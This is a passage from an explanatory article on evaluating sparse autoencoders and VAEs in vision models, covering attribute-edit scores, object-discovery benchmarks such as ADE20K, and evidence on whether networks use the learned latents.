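They made the image pairs mentioned earlier by using an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. If a plain belly becomes striped, a latent matched to "striped" should switch on and a latent matched to "plain" should switch off. Their score, TAPAScore, is 2 if this always happens and 0 if nothing changes. If the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

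Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. This is plausibly because attributes in photographs occur together. A latent for a striped species can match the label "striped belly" on ordinary photographs but may not respond when someone adds stripes to a different species. The factors in dSprites and Shapes3D vary independently, which prevents this kind of false match.

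Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. They found that TAPAScore fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE, while a common measure of whether each latent responds to similar images barely changed. Supervised linear probes matched the bird attributes much better than even the best SAEs did.

This test changes the image and measures how the latent responds. It can therefore show that a latent responds to an attribute, but not that the vision model uses the latent. Steering could test that by changing the latent and observing the output. The test also counts only whether a latent is on or off, so even if a single latent tracked an object's size perfectly, the score would ignore how it became stronger as the object grew. VAE latents are almost never exactly zero, so comparing an SAE with a beta-VAE would require a different rule.

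### Finding objects without labels

SAEs can find many more concepts than a VAE with ten latents could represent. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from the vision model DINOv3. They tested whether individual latents matched the labelled object classes in ADE20K, a set of photographs not used to train the SAEs.

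They compared the SAEs with three older methods: k-means, which assigns each patch to one cluster; PCA; and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF), which adds up learned directions in amounts that can't be negative. In the table, average precision measures how well the best latent for a class ranks patches of that class above others. Purity is the proportion of a latent's 16 strongest patches that belong to the class, and coverage is the proportion of classes with an average precision of at least 0.3.

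| Method | Active per patch | Average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 3% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 8% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 8% |
| ReLU SAE | 379 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 26% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 64 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 58% |

The SAEs did much better on precision and coverage, while k-means had the highest purity. K-means would score this way if it split each class into many small clusters, each accurate but covering only part of the class. Splitting is therefore a problem for older methods too, and the Matryoshka design seems to reduce it.

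Part of the SAEs' lead over PCA may come from having more candidates for the best match, since PCA had only 256 directions. But k-means had as many clusters as the SAEs had latents, so width alone doesn't explain the difference. The host network also mattered. With activations from another vision model, Perception Encoder, the Matryoshka SAE with TopK covered only 9% of the classes.

Beattie and colleagues also trained SAEs on photographs of fish and of butterflies. Rarer fish body parts were harder to recover. For the butterflies, they ranked latents by how well they separated three pairs of lookalike subspecies, and one of them, a specialist, examined the top five for each pair. Between 60% and 100% matched known distinguishing traits, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. One latent also revealed a mislabelled specimen. This is evidence that a person can say what some SAE latents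 mean, although these were selected for separating the subspecies.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked in DINOv2 for latents that responded to nearly all the image classes in a broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to none outside it. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE latents, 6 among the same number of random directions, and none among the model's 61,440 original features. The SAEs clearly captured structure that random directions missed, but only about one SAE latent in a thousand met this criterion.

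### Does the network use these latents?

A VAE's decoder receives only the latents, so it has to use them to draw the image. An SAE is trained on the activations of a network that already works, so its latents may accurately describe patterns in those activations without being the units the network uses.

A readable description is not enough to show that a latent is interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random weights scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a latent can be easy to describe even when training has had little influence on its direction.

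The method used to describe a latent can also mislead. Researchers often look at the images that activate it most, but those images may share several properties. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives a vision model a blank white image, artificially activates one latent, and prompts a connected language model to describe the image. The description then depends on the latent's effect, not on whatever else the example images contain. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that this method depends on a language model that shares a representation with the vision model, and describes the precise meaning of visual features as still hard to establish.

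There is also evidence that some SAE latents affect the network's output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) identifies meaningful latents in language models from the SAE's weights, then removes them on tokens related to their meaning. This changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, depending on the model and layer. Removing comparison latents that were active at the same positions and had decoder directions of similar length gave medians of only 0.0001 to 0.005. The comparison favours the meaningful latents somewhat, because the researchers chose the others for lacking a clear connection to particular tokens, but it still shows that removing the meaningful latents changes the model's predictions.

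A latent can also be important without matching a factor that a person would list. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes latents that carry a particular piece of information from "pointer-like" latents, which support an operation. A comparison with known factors would count pointer-like latents as failures even if the network depended on them.

Knowing that a VAE uses its latents is less useful when the latents are hard to name. On CelebA, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* reports a DCI disentanglement of 0.10 for the plain VAE and 0.09 for beta-VAE, measured against ten facial attributes that often occur together. Changing any of beta-VAE's ten latents substantially changed the reconstructed faces, but with a disentanglement score this low, few of those latents can have corresponded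 to a single labelled attribute.
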